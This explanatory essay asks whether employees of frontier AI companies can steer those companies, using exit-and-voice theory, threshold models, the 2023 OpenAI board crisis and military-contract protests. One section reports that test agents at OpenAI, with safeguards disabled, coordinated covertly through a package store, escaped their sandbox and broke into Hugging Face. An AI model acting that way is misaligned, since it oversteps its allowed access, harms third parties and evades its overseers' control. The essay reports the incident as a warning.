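# Can employees steer AI companies from within? The case for and against employee engagement with AI policy

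## What does steering AI development from within mean?

Steering AI development from within means that people who work at AI companies try to change what those companies build, how fast they build it and which laws they ask for. This includes a researcher arguing with a manager over a safety test and a thousand employees signing a public letter. Most of these people are insiders, meaning current employees of a company that develops AI. The employers that matter most are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

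People who agree that the technology is dangerous disagree about whether such efforts do any good. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, and he offers two reasons: many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make talent harder to hire and keep. (He credits journalists and outside experts with part of that record, so his praise is not for insiders alone.)

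Others share the alarm but conclude that employees should leave. They argue that conscientious staff make commercial development look respectable to recruits, governments and the public, while nobody effectively checks it. The best-known recent appeal to leave is *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow a dangerous race enough. He says he is not judging those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI by other means, and he says it needs people. His interest in recruiting is a reason to read the appeal with some care, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

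### The companies and the break-ins of 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was putting market share ahead of safety. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can pay for AI research out of advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors and on what customers pay for their models, and in September 2026 both were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic did so in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised afterwards that the company would not give in to business pressure, but Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, saw an apparent conflict between selling shares and the promise to put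 safety before speed. So when employees ask one of these companies to delay a model, they are asking it to give up money and perhaps let a competitor get ahead.

The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. An agent is an AI model that operates software by itself to pursue a goal. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and it had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", an environment meant to have no internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that only its staff could use.

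*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes how the agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, which they used to coordinate without human direction. They got onto the internet and combined publicly exposed login credentials with security flaws to enter Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. It called the episode a "warning shot", but stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal production environment and that no customer data had been affected.

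By OpenAI's own account, its agents had unexpectedly exchanged messages through the package store in May and caused an outage there in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. Wright notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar autonomous hacks.

Until then, staff had mostly thought of loss of control as a future risk. After July, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast, according to nine people cited in a report carried by The Irish Times. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately controlling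 how fast AI capabilities advance. In late November, Wright reported that both companies had continued training more powerful models and that rank-and-file researchers thought their leaders were not listening.

Critics of participation can point out that OpenAI employed safety researchers throughout this period and the warnings in May still went unheeded. Supporters can reply that such warnings appear first on a company's internal systems, where only employees can act on them. Both points are fair, since employees can be necessary for acting on early warnings without being enough to ensure that the company heeds them.

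### Three claims that need different evidence

The first claim is that insiders can change company decisions, such as whether to release a model, whom to sell it to, or how much to spend on testing. This claim is the easiest to examine because decisions have dates and someone usually reports them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small example, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

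The second claim, that insiders can change public policy, is stronger than the first. Employees can address legislators directly or try to change what their employer lobbies for, but in either case the company is one voice among many. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single federal court, and a stop order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin urges Anthropic's staff to tell the company that the proposal is bad. If they persuaded Anthropic to rewrite it, they would have changed the company's lobbying position, which is a success under the first claim, but public policy would not change until Congress passed a law.

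The third claim is that the good insiders do outweighs the harm of their participation, which includes the respectability they lend and the skilled work they put into the systems they worry about. Someone can accept the first two claims and still reject this one. Bengio comes close to this position. He agrees that insiders have unusual means "to effect positive change", but asks them to leave anyway. Someone else might think that insiders seldom win an argument but still want them to stay, because their replacements would care less. A list of concessions can't settle this kind of disagreement, because it depends on what would have happened if these people had worked elsewhere.

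### What employees actually do

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and used a broad definition of activism, from private conversations with decision-makers to boycotts and strikes. He also counted academics, students and campaigners. The forms open to employees are fewer:

- Internal argument: after Coxon's resignation, some AI workers urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.
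- Refusing a task: Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI researchers jointly declining to build a model design that would be harder to monitor.
- Public comment: Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.
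- Joint letters: some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and more than 1,000 AI company employees backed the Pacing the Frontier letter of 2026.
- Testimony: Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 what the company's own research showed about its effects on teenagers.
- Whistleblowing, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it: before she testified, Haugen had given that internal research to the *Wall Street Journal*.
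- Resignation: Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and explained why in a *New York Times* essay.

The refusal is the only invented example on the list. Outsiders are also least likely to hear about this form, because a researcher who quietly declines an assignment leaves no public trace. Employees can use most of these forms alone or together, and some now organise across companies. The Irish Times describes one such group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to get stronger safeguards.

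### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a citizen emigrates or an employee quits. For AI companies, it is useful to count refusing to join as exit too. Voice means trying to change the organisation while still a member of it, by objecting, arguing or organising. Belfield, who applies the idea to AI workers, quotes Hirschman's description of voice as trying to "change, rather than escape from" an objectionable state of affairs. On the list above, a resignation is exit, while an insider's argument, refusal, letter or public comment is voice.

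A departure shows executives that something is wrong, but they may need a complaint to learn what it is. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations from the same week in February 2026 that illustrate the difference. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say specifically why he was leaving. Hitzig stated her objections to OpenAI's advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. OpenAI's executives would know where to start if they wanted to keep employees with similar concerns, but it is much harder to tell from Sharma's letter what Anthropic should have changed.

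Hitzig's essay also shows that leaving and speaking can go together, and Coxon's resignation is a better example. Antonin (2026) recounts in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before his equity vested and pointed out that he therefore had nothing more to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic. Giving up the money made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. His resignation also prompted people who had stayed to speak up. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but that public endorsement from key staff still at the company was new. Hubinger's comment was one of these endorsements. Hirschman himself returned to the question of how far exit strengthens voice in general, or weakens it by removing the people who care most.

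Hirschman thought that loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, mostly delayed exit and encouraged voice, because a loyal member stays and tries to repair things. In a workplace, however, a manager may treat an objector as disloyal, so a loyal employee says nothing. Researchers who study employment have therefore added a response distinct from voice, sometimes called toleration, in which people know about a problem but stay and keep quiet. Coxon described something close to this at Anthropic in remarks to *Time* that Bengio quotes. He said people there had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

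### How to tell whether employees changed anything

We sort the cases by what the employees asked for, what the company or government then did, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether the change lasted.

Newspapers usually answer the first two questions. Most claims of influence run into difficulty with the third, which is whether the employees' action caused the company's decision. Suppose an imaginary AI company, Halden, has 2,000 employees. On 1 March its testers find that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. On 2 March the head of security tells the board that the release can't go ahead. On 4 March, 400 employees sign a petition asking Halden to hold the release until an outside team has tested the model. On 5 March Halden's largest customer, a bank, refuses to take the model. On 11 March the chief executive announces a six-week delay. The fault prompted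 both the petition and the delay, and Halden would have delayed the release even if nobody in charge had read the petition.

Suppose companies that find such a fault delay the release seven times in ten when nobody petitions and nine times in ten when somebody does, and that a petition never makes a company less willing to delay. Then of every nine delays that follow a petition, seven would have happened anyway and the petition caused two. An employee might reasonably think that effect worth the trouble of signing, but it is much smaller than it would seem to someone who assumed that petitions caused every delay that followed them.

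Halden's concession looks even smaller in light of the other questions. The employees asked for outside testing and got a delay, which is part of what they wanted and arguably the part that was easier for Halden to grant. If Halden releases its next model on schedule in September, again with no outside testers, the change will have lasted for one product.

Dated internal documents, or the behaviour of a rival that found the same fault but faced no petition, would be better evidence on the third question than the accounts of the employees and executives involved. Employees like to think that their effort mattered, and executives may be reluctant to admit giving way because that could invite another petition. The test can also miss real influence. A company that expects an outcry may drop a plan before anyone outside the boardroom hears of it, leaving no request or visible concession to examine.

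OpenAI's change of position on regulation in 2026 is a real case with the same difficulty. Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill in California on independent audits. A spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" drives policy. People close to the companies told Curi that political backlash had grown, some regulation had come to seem inevitable, and executives now preferred to shape the rules. All three explanations could be partly true. Nobody disputes that the company moved, which answers the second question. Interested parties give different answers to the third. The California endorsement was too recent for anyone to answer the fourth when Curi published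 on 2 October.

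## Where does employees' leverage come from?

Employees have leverage when they can harm the company or withhold something it needs. Staff at AI companies can do this because few other people can do their work, because they learn about new models and accidents before outsiders do, and because they can act together. Not every employee has all three advantages. A researcher whom several rivals want to hire can bargain alone, but a new engineer may have almost no influence until hundreds of colleagues sign the same letter.

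### Few people can do the work

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers should refuse to work with companies whose results they disagree with. He said each researcher has a lot of power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". The remark, which opens Belfield's 2020 paper, carries some weight because Hassabis was describing power over employers like himself.

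In *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI describes a severe shortage of people who can build the most advanced models. An accomplished technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor says that number has since grown, but very few people can improve on the best models. Most technology firms can choose among thousands of candidates for a typical job, but an AI company that loses a research team may need people with doctorates in the right specialty, which take years to earn. The investor concludes that losing staff could be fatal to such a company and claims that its executives privately agree.

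Pay has risen accordingly. Belfield cites 2018 figures of $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock for specialists with little or no industry experience, and millions for top names. Brookings reports that by early 2025 standout researchers were getting $5 million a year or more. Companies then spent much of that year trying to hire one another's staff, and Curi reports that packages for the most elite reached hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures cover different groups of people, so they aren't directly comparable, but top pay clearly rose a great deal.

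Pay is only a rough guide to leverage, though, because a company may much prefer paying someone more to delaying a model. Employees who would forfeit shares by leaving may also have a reason to keep quiet. Still, researchers bargain for more than money. Curi lists loose rules on public comment among their perks, which let them criticise rivals and argue about the AI race online. An anonymous OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers, though this is only one person's opinion.

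The scarcity of researchers doesn't give any one of them a veto over a release. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and as the Brookings commentary points out, a company's leaders control that budget. When people resign because they can't change the company's direction, others take their place.

The same shortage gives recruits leverage. Before accepting an offer, they can negotiate for a larger alignment team, a published safety plan or a policy that protects whistleblowers. If they decline, they can tell the recruiter which of these was missing. The recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager, and if enough candidates give the same reason, the complaint may reach the people who set strategy. The evidence that this works is anecdotal, and the tactic presumably works badly when the next candidate is equally good and doesn't ask for these things.

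### Belfield's account of bargaining power

Belfield's paper was an early attempt to explain why AI workers had won some of their disputes. It borrows its definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to inflict losses on the other side if the two sides fail to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

He thought that the nature of the work favoured employees. Technology products need continual maintenance, so a company can't stockpile them and wait out a dispute, and it can't carry on advanced research with only a few staff. Companies that sell to the public are also more vulnerable to bad publicity than those with a few large clients; he contrasted Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company. AI workers also seemed unusually willing to leave on principle. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society,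 compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.

Belfield left open whether the supply of skilled people would catch up with demand. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, and governments were paying for more doctorates. He also left open whether a larger workforce would still share a culture once its members no longer all met at the same small conferences.

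Pay in the 2020s suggests that demand for the best researchers stayed well ahead of supply, though the same may not be true for other employees. Cohesion is harder to judge. Employees of rival companies signed joint letters and met one another in 2026, more coordination than Belfield could report. But the disputes he studied, such as the one over Project Maven, were mostly about particular uses of the technology. A company can drop one contract and keep its main business, whereas employees who want slower development are objecting to the main business. Their workplaces have also grown. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and about 4,500 in 2026, so an organiser there now needs nearly six times as many signatures to reach the same share of the staff.

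In an appendix, Belfield also describes AI workers as "veto players", a political science term for people who must agree before anything can change. He was writing about military AI, where governments and managers had apparently assumed that they only needed to agree with each other. Curi found in 2026 that any deal the companies reached with the Trump administration, or with one another, would also have to satisfy their top scientists, and that researchers had already complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. This kind of veto lets researchers block a deal but doesn't give them the power to write a better one.

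### What employees know before outsiders do

Employees work with models that nobody else has seen. The early warnings of the Hugging Face break-in appeared inside OpenAI, so even a skilled outside expert could hardly have raised them.

Executives depend on this knowledge as well. The investor writing for Brookings argues that staff may spot risks before their leaders do, and that they know which fixes might help and which would backfire. If engineers tell a chief executive that a safeguard won't work, the executive can overrule them but will struggle to show that they are wrong without asking other engineers.

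Belfield explains the influence of AI researchers' expertise by comparing them with the scientists who advised governments on nuclear weapons and climate change. Research on such groups suggests that they persuade best when an issue is uncertain and politically prominent, when they have good data and access to decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. It also helps to get involved early, before the terms of the debate have settled. Belfield expected outside debates about AI to settle gradually, leaving researchers less time to influence them. Inside a company, however, people must decide again with each new model whether it is safe to release, and the staff who test it are involved from the start.

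Employees' knowledge gives them less leverage than it might because using it can be risky. They can tell a manager what they know without much risk, but a manager who already knows may not care, and employees who take it further can lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. Inside knowledge also can't settle every policy question, since someone can know exactly how a model failed a test without knowing what the law should require.

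### Why discontent can stay hidden

A manager can easily sideline one objector but not half the department, so each person who objects makes it safer for the next. This also means that many employees may stay silent even though they would sign a letter if others went first.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. This is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. Most of his examples involve a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, a researcher with several job offers would probably have a lower threshold than someone whose shares are about to vest.

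Suppose 100 employees are considering an open letter and can all see how many people have signed. One has a threshold of 0 and will sign first. Another has a threshold of 1 and will sign once one colleague has, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's signature is enough for the second to sign, their two signatures are enough for the third, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

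If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the letter stops at one name. The employee with a threshold of 0 still signs, but nobody will sign after seeing only one name, because the next two people are each waiting for a second signature. The two workforces are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but a journalist would probably describe the first company as in revolt and the second as having one eccentric employee.

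Let F(x) be the share of employees whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have signed after t rounds. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), because the employees who have signed by the next round are exactly those whose thresholds are at or below the current share. Signing stops when F(r) = r. In the altered company this happens at 1%, since only 1% of the staff have a threshold of 1% or less.

An organiser can get round the gap by keeping the letter sealed until 50 people have agreed to sign. Each signer then knows that a published letter will carry at least 49 other names, so everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can safely agree. The altered company still has exactly 50 such people. Once the organiser publishes, the person who was waiting for 50 signatures adds theirs, and the rest follow until all 100 have signed. A seal at three signatures would have been enough to close this particular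 gap, but an organiser can't see people's thresholds and so can't know where the gaps are. But the method requires everyone to trust whoever holds the list.

With real letters, people don't know their exact thresholds, and they care who has signed as well as how many. They may also see only what their own team is doing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes act a little before or after their threshold. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome less sensitive to a single missing person, because someone else could act early by chance and keep the chain going. Macy and Evtushenko had expected that the randomness might make the outcome harder to predict.

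Randomness in people's behavior doesn't remove the difficulty of inferring their views from whether they protest. Macy and Evtushenko give the example of a group in which every member has a threshold of one, meaning that each would act as soon as one other person did. If everyone sticks exactly to their threshold, nobody ever acts. An absence of protest at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that its staff are content. Similarly, a letter that nearly everybody signs doesn't show that nearly everybody felt strongly about it.

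### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, an arrangement intended to keep investors from running the company. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

They gave few details at the time. More emerged in May 2026, when several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the former director Helen Toner said there was no single cause, and described Altman's pattern of behaviour, which included resisting the board's oversight. She said that one starting point was a conversation in which Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist,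 a co-founder and a director, confided his concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

The dismissal therefore shows how inside knowledge gives employees leverage, since the outside directors learned from a senior employee what they might not have found out alone. The staff then used their numbers against the directors. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The same day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman.

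Around 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever himself signed, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

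The board held out at first, prepared to find out whether people would really quit. But the staff could find work elsewhere. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and one investor told the reporters that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back and were exploring legal action. Late on Tuesday 21 November, he returned as chief executive. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, kept his.

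The employees had a financial interest in Altman's return. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale had been in its final stages. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the sale was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back, and that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff's letter. After Altman returned, the sale was back on track, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

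Money alone does not explain why 747 people signed. Some admired Altman, and others, like Sutskever, feared that the company would collapse. Wccftech, summarising a Business Insider article, reported that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff and that some employees felt pressure to sign. This account is second-hand, but such pressure would be unsurprising. When 700 of 770 colleagues have signed and the dismissed chief executive seems likely to return, refusing may be riskier than signing, so the last signatures are weak evidence of what those people wanted.

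The staff who signed the letter got Altman back as chief executive and most of the board removed, and he was still running the company in 2026. It is less clear whether he would have returned without them, because Microsoft and the investors were also pressing the board. The threat to leave probably still mattered a good deal, because the directors could refuse the investors but could not run a research company with only 23 people left.

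This leverage helped the chief executive and the share price. It also removed directors who had tried to hold him to account, the opposite of what advocates of employee power usually hope for. The staff had unusual help, including a guaranteed job for anyone who left and investors who wanted the same result. Employees asking a company to slow down would probably have neither. A competitor might gladly hire them, but only to build the same technology, and most investors would oppose a slowdown.

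### What could weaken employees' position

The investor writing for Brookings expected the power of AI staff to grow along with the technology. Belfield, more cautiously, thought employees would lose some of their power if the supply of trained people exceeded demand, or if companies moved from research towards applying existing methods, which might require less skill. He did not consider that AI might do the research.

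Companies now report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure calls for some caution because it is self-reported and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

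Belfield's argument suggests that this will reduce employees' bargaining power, though neither company has reported that it will. A walkout does less damage if work continues without the people who left. In 2023 OpenAI could not have kept going with 3% of its staff. A company whose models could keep even half of its projects moving for three months would have time to hire replacements, so its board could risk testing whether employees would really leave.

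Automation may not affect all employees' leverage equally or quickly. While models still need direction and correction, people who can provide it become more valuable, and a few senior researchers could gain leverage. Engineers whose tasks the models can finish alone would lose leverage first, and they are the ones who most depend on acting in large groups. With a smaller staff, fewer people would see an unreleased model misbehave, and the company could more easily identify who had talked.

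## What did protests against military work achieve?

Google's employees have twice asked the company to stay out of military AI. In 2018, about three months after the press revealed its work on a Pentagon contract, Google agreed to let the contract lapse. In 2026, it signed a broader agreement with the Pentagon within hours of a letter in which employees asked it to refuse. These two protests are the closest comparison available because the company, the customer and the basic demand were the same, although much else had changed.

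### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Google had a $9 million contract to build the image-recognition software, according to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022). Many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

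The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, as Gray (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their demands that Google cancel the contract and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the work would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent.

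By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from a Pentagon AI project, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total soon reached about 4,000. A dozen employees resigned, Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*.

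A smaller protest by nine Google engineers may have mattered more. To compete for secure government contracts, Google needed an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all its others. The engineers it asked to build this refused. Boag and colleagues write that coworkers called them the "Group of Nine", and that Google did not want to alienate such influential people or work around them. The letter embarrassed Google, but the nine engineers withheld work it needed to bid against Amazon and Microsoft for much larger contracts.

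On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. Google would keep working on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI work, according to The Intercept (2018). A week later Google published its AI principles, pledging not to build AI for surveillance that violated international norms, or for weapons or other technology designed mainly to injure people or directly help injure them. Later that year it dropped its bid for the $10 billion contract.

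The employees therefore got part of what they had asked for. They had wanted Google to cancel the contract and renounce all warfare technology. Google let the contract run out and renounced only weapons, which could arguably still allow software that picks out vehicles in drone footage.

Google might have dropped Maven even without the protest, because the contract was small and the press coverage was bad. The best evidence that the protest mattered comes from the Pentagon. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some officials there were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after its employees protested. These officials had no reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence, though they may simply have believed the usual account of why Google left.

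### How Google's weapons pledge ended

The pledge lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He also said the principles had not changed, because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

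Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind for more than two years, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He seems right at least about the wording, since the 2018 text named uses that Google would refuse, whereas a company that only weighs benefits against harms hasn't ruled anything out. Google changed its mind, perhaps for good reasons, and could do so easily because its executives had written the pledge and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

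Google had also become more willing to fire protesters. Some of its employees campaigned, as No Tech for Apartheid, against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and fired a number of them after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024. The organisers put the total at 50, according to a CNN headline cited in *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025).

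Protest had also become harder to organise. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname. Laura Nolan said Google learned from the episode to restrict internal communication, and that it closed many mailing lists and its internal social network.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

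In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing $200 million contract prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed.

The two sides argued partly about how much the law forbids. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it. This can amount to mass surveillance of Americans, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

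In the last week of February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to agree. According to Turner, his threats included cancelling the contract, using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its model, and declaring the company a "supply chain risk". That label, normally reserved for compromised foreign firms, would stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic, which challenged it in court.

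Researchers at rival companies then took Anthropic's side. The non-profit Protect Democracy organised a legal brief in which AI professionals told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Staff at OpenAI and Google signed, including 18 people from Google DeepMind. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who spoke out publicly while Google stayed silent. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not, although Turner sent its lawyers several memos urging it to.

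A federal judge later called the Pentagon's label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". It is hard to say whether the researchers' brief influenced her, since Anthropic's lawyers would have made the legal case without it. The brief's effect on Google's negotiations is better documented. A former official told the *New York Times* that the signatures had added to some officials' fears that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. The brief may have slowed the deal. It may also have given the Pentagon more reason to insist on terms that left Google no way to object later, but this is speculation.

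At OpenAI, protest produced a visible concession. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so its own military deal angered employees, and at least one senior person resigned. Customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees can claim some credit, but nobody outside the company can tell how much was due to the boycott.

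### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner began his campaign after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities, but he widened his aim when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic.

His plan relied on the scarcity of top researchers. He thought Google would ignore a strike, a sit-in or the departure of 100 research engineers like himself, but would listen if a few people it couldn't replace were ready to leave. He then decided he might need only one, Dean, who helped lead Gemini, Google's main AI model. He also thought Pichai could break up a larger group by offering its most senior members $15 million each to stay, because once a few had accepted, the others would no longer believe that leaving would achieve anything.

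Dean, Hassabis and Google DeepMind had all signed a 2018 public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wanted Dean to know that he had support, so he posted criticism of the Pentagon's terms in an internal discussion channel and privately invited those who reacted with a heart to sign a petition. About 250 employees signed within a day or two. They asked Dean to use all his influence to prevent any deal that crossed "basic red lines" like Anthropic's.

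Many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the organisers limited the petition to surveillance of Americans to improve its chances. Turner now regrets this and thinks they should not have made concessions before negotiations began.

He also used his holiday to write a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It contained two limits:

- A human would have to exercise appropriate control over each use of force in which Google's AI helped to select or engage a target.
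- Google's AI could not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of investigation.

Under Turner's plan, if a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful, then decide case by case. A seven-person review body, reporting to the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. It could not block a contract, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any case where executives overrode its advice. To make the plan tolerable to Google's cloud business, Turner gave that business two of the seven seats and capped delays at ten days. One of the experts in military and surveillance law who reviewed the draft called it "actually pretty good".

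Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months, and he never received one. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

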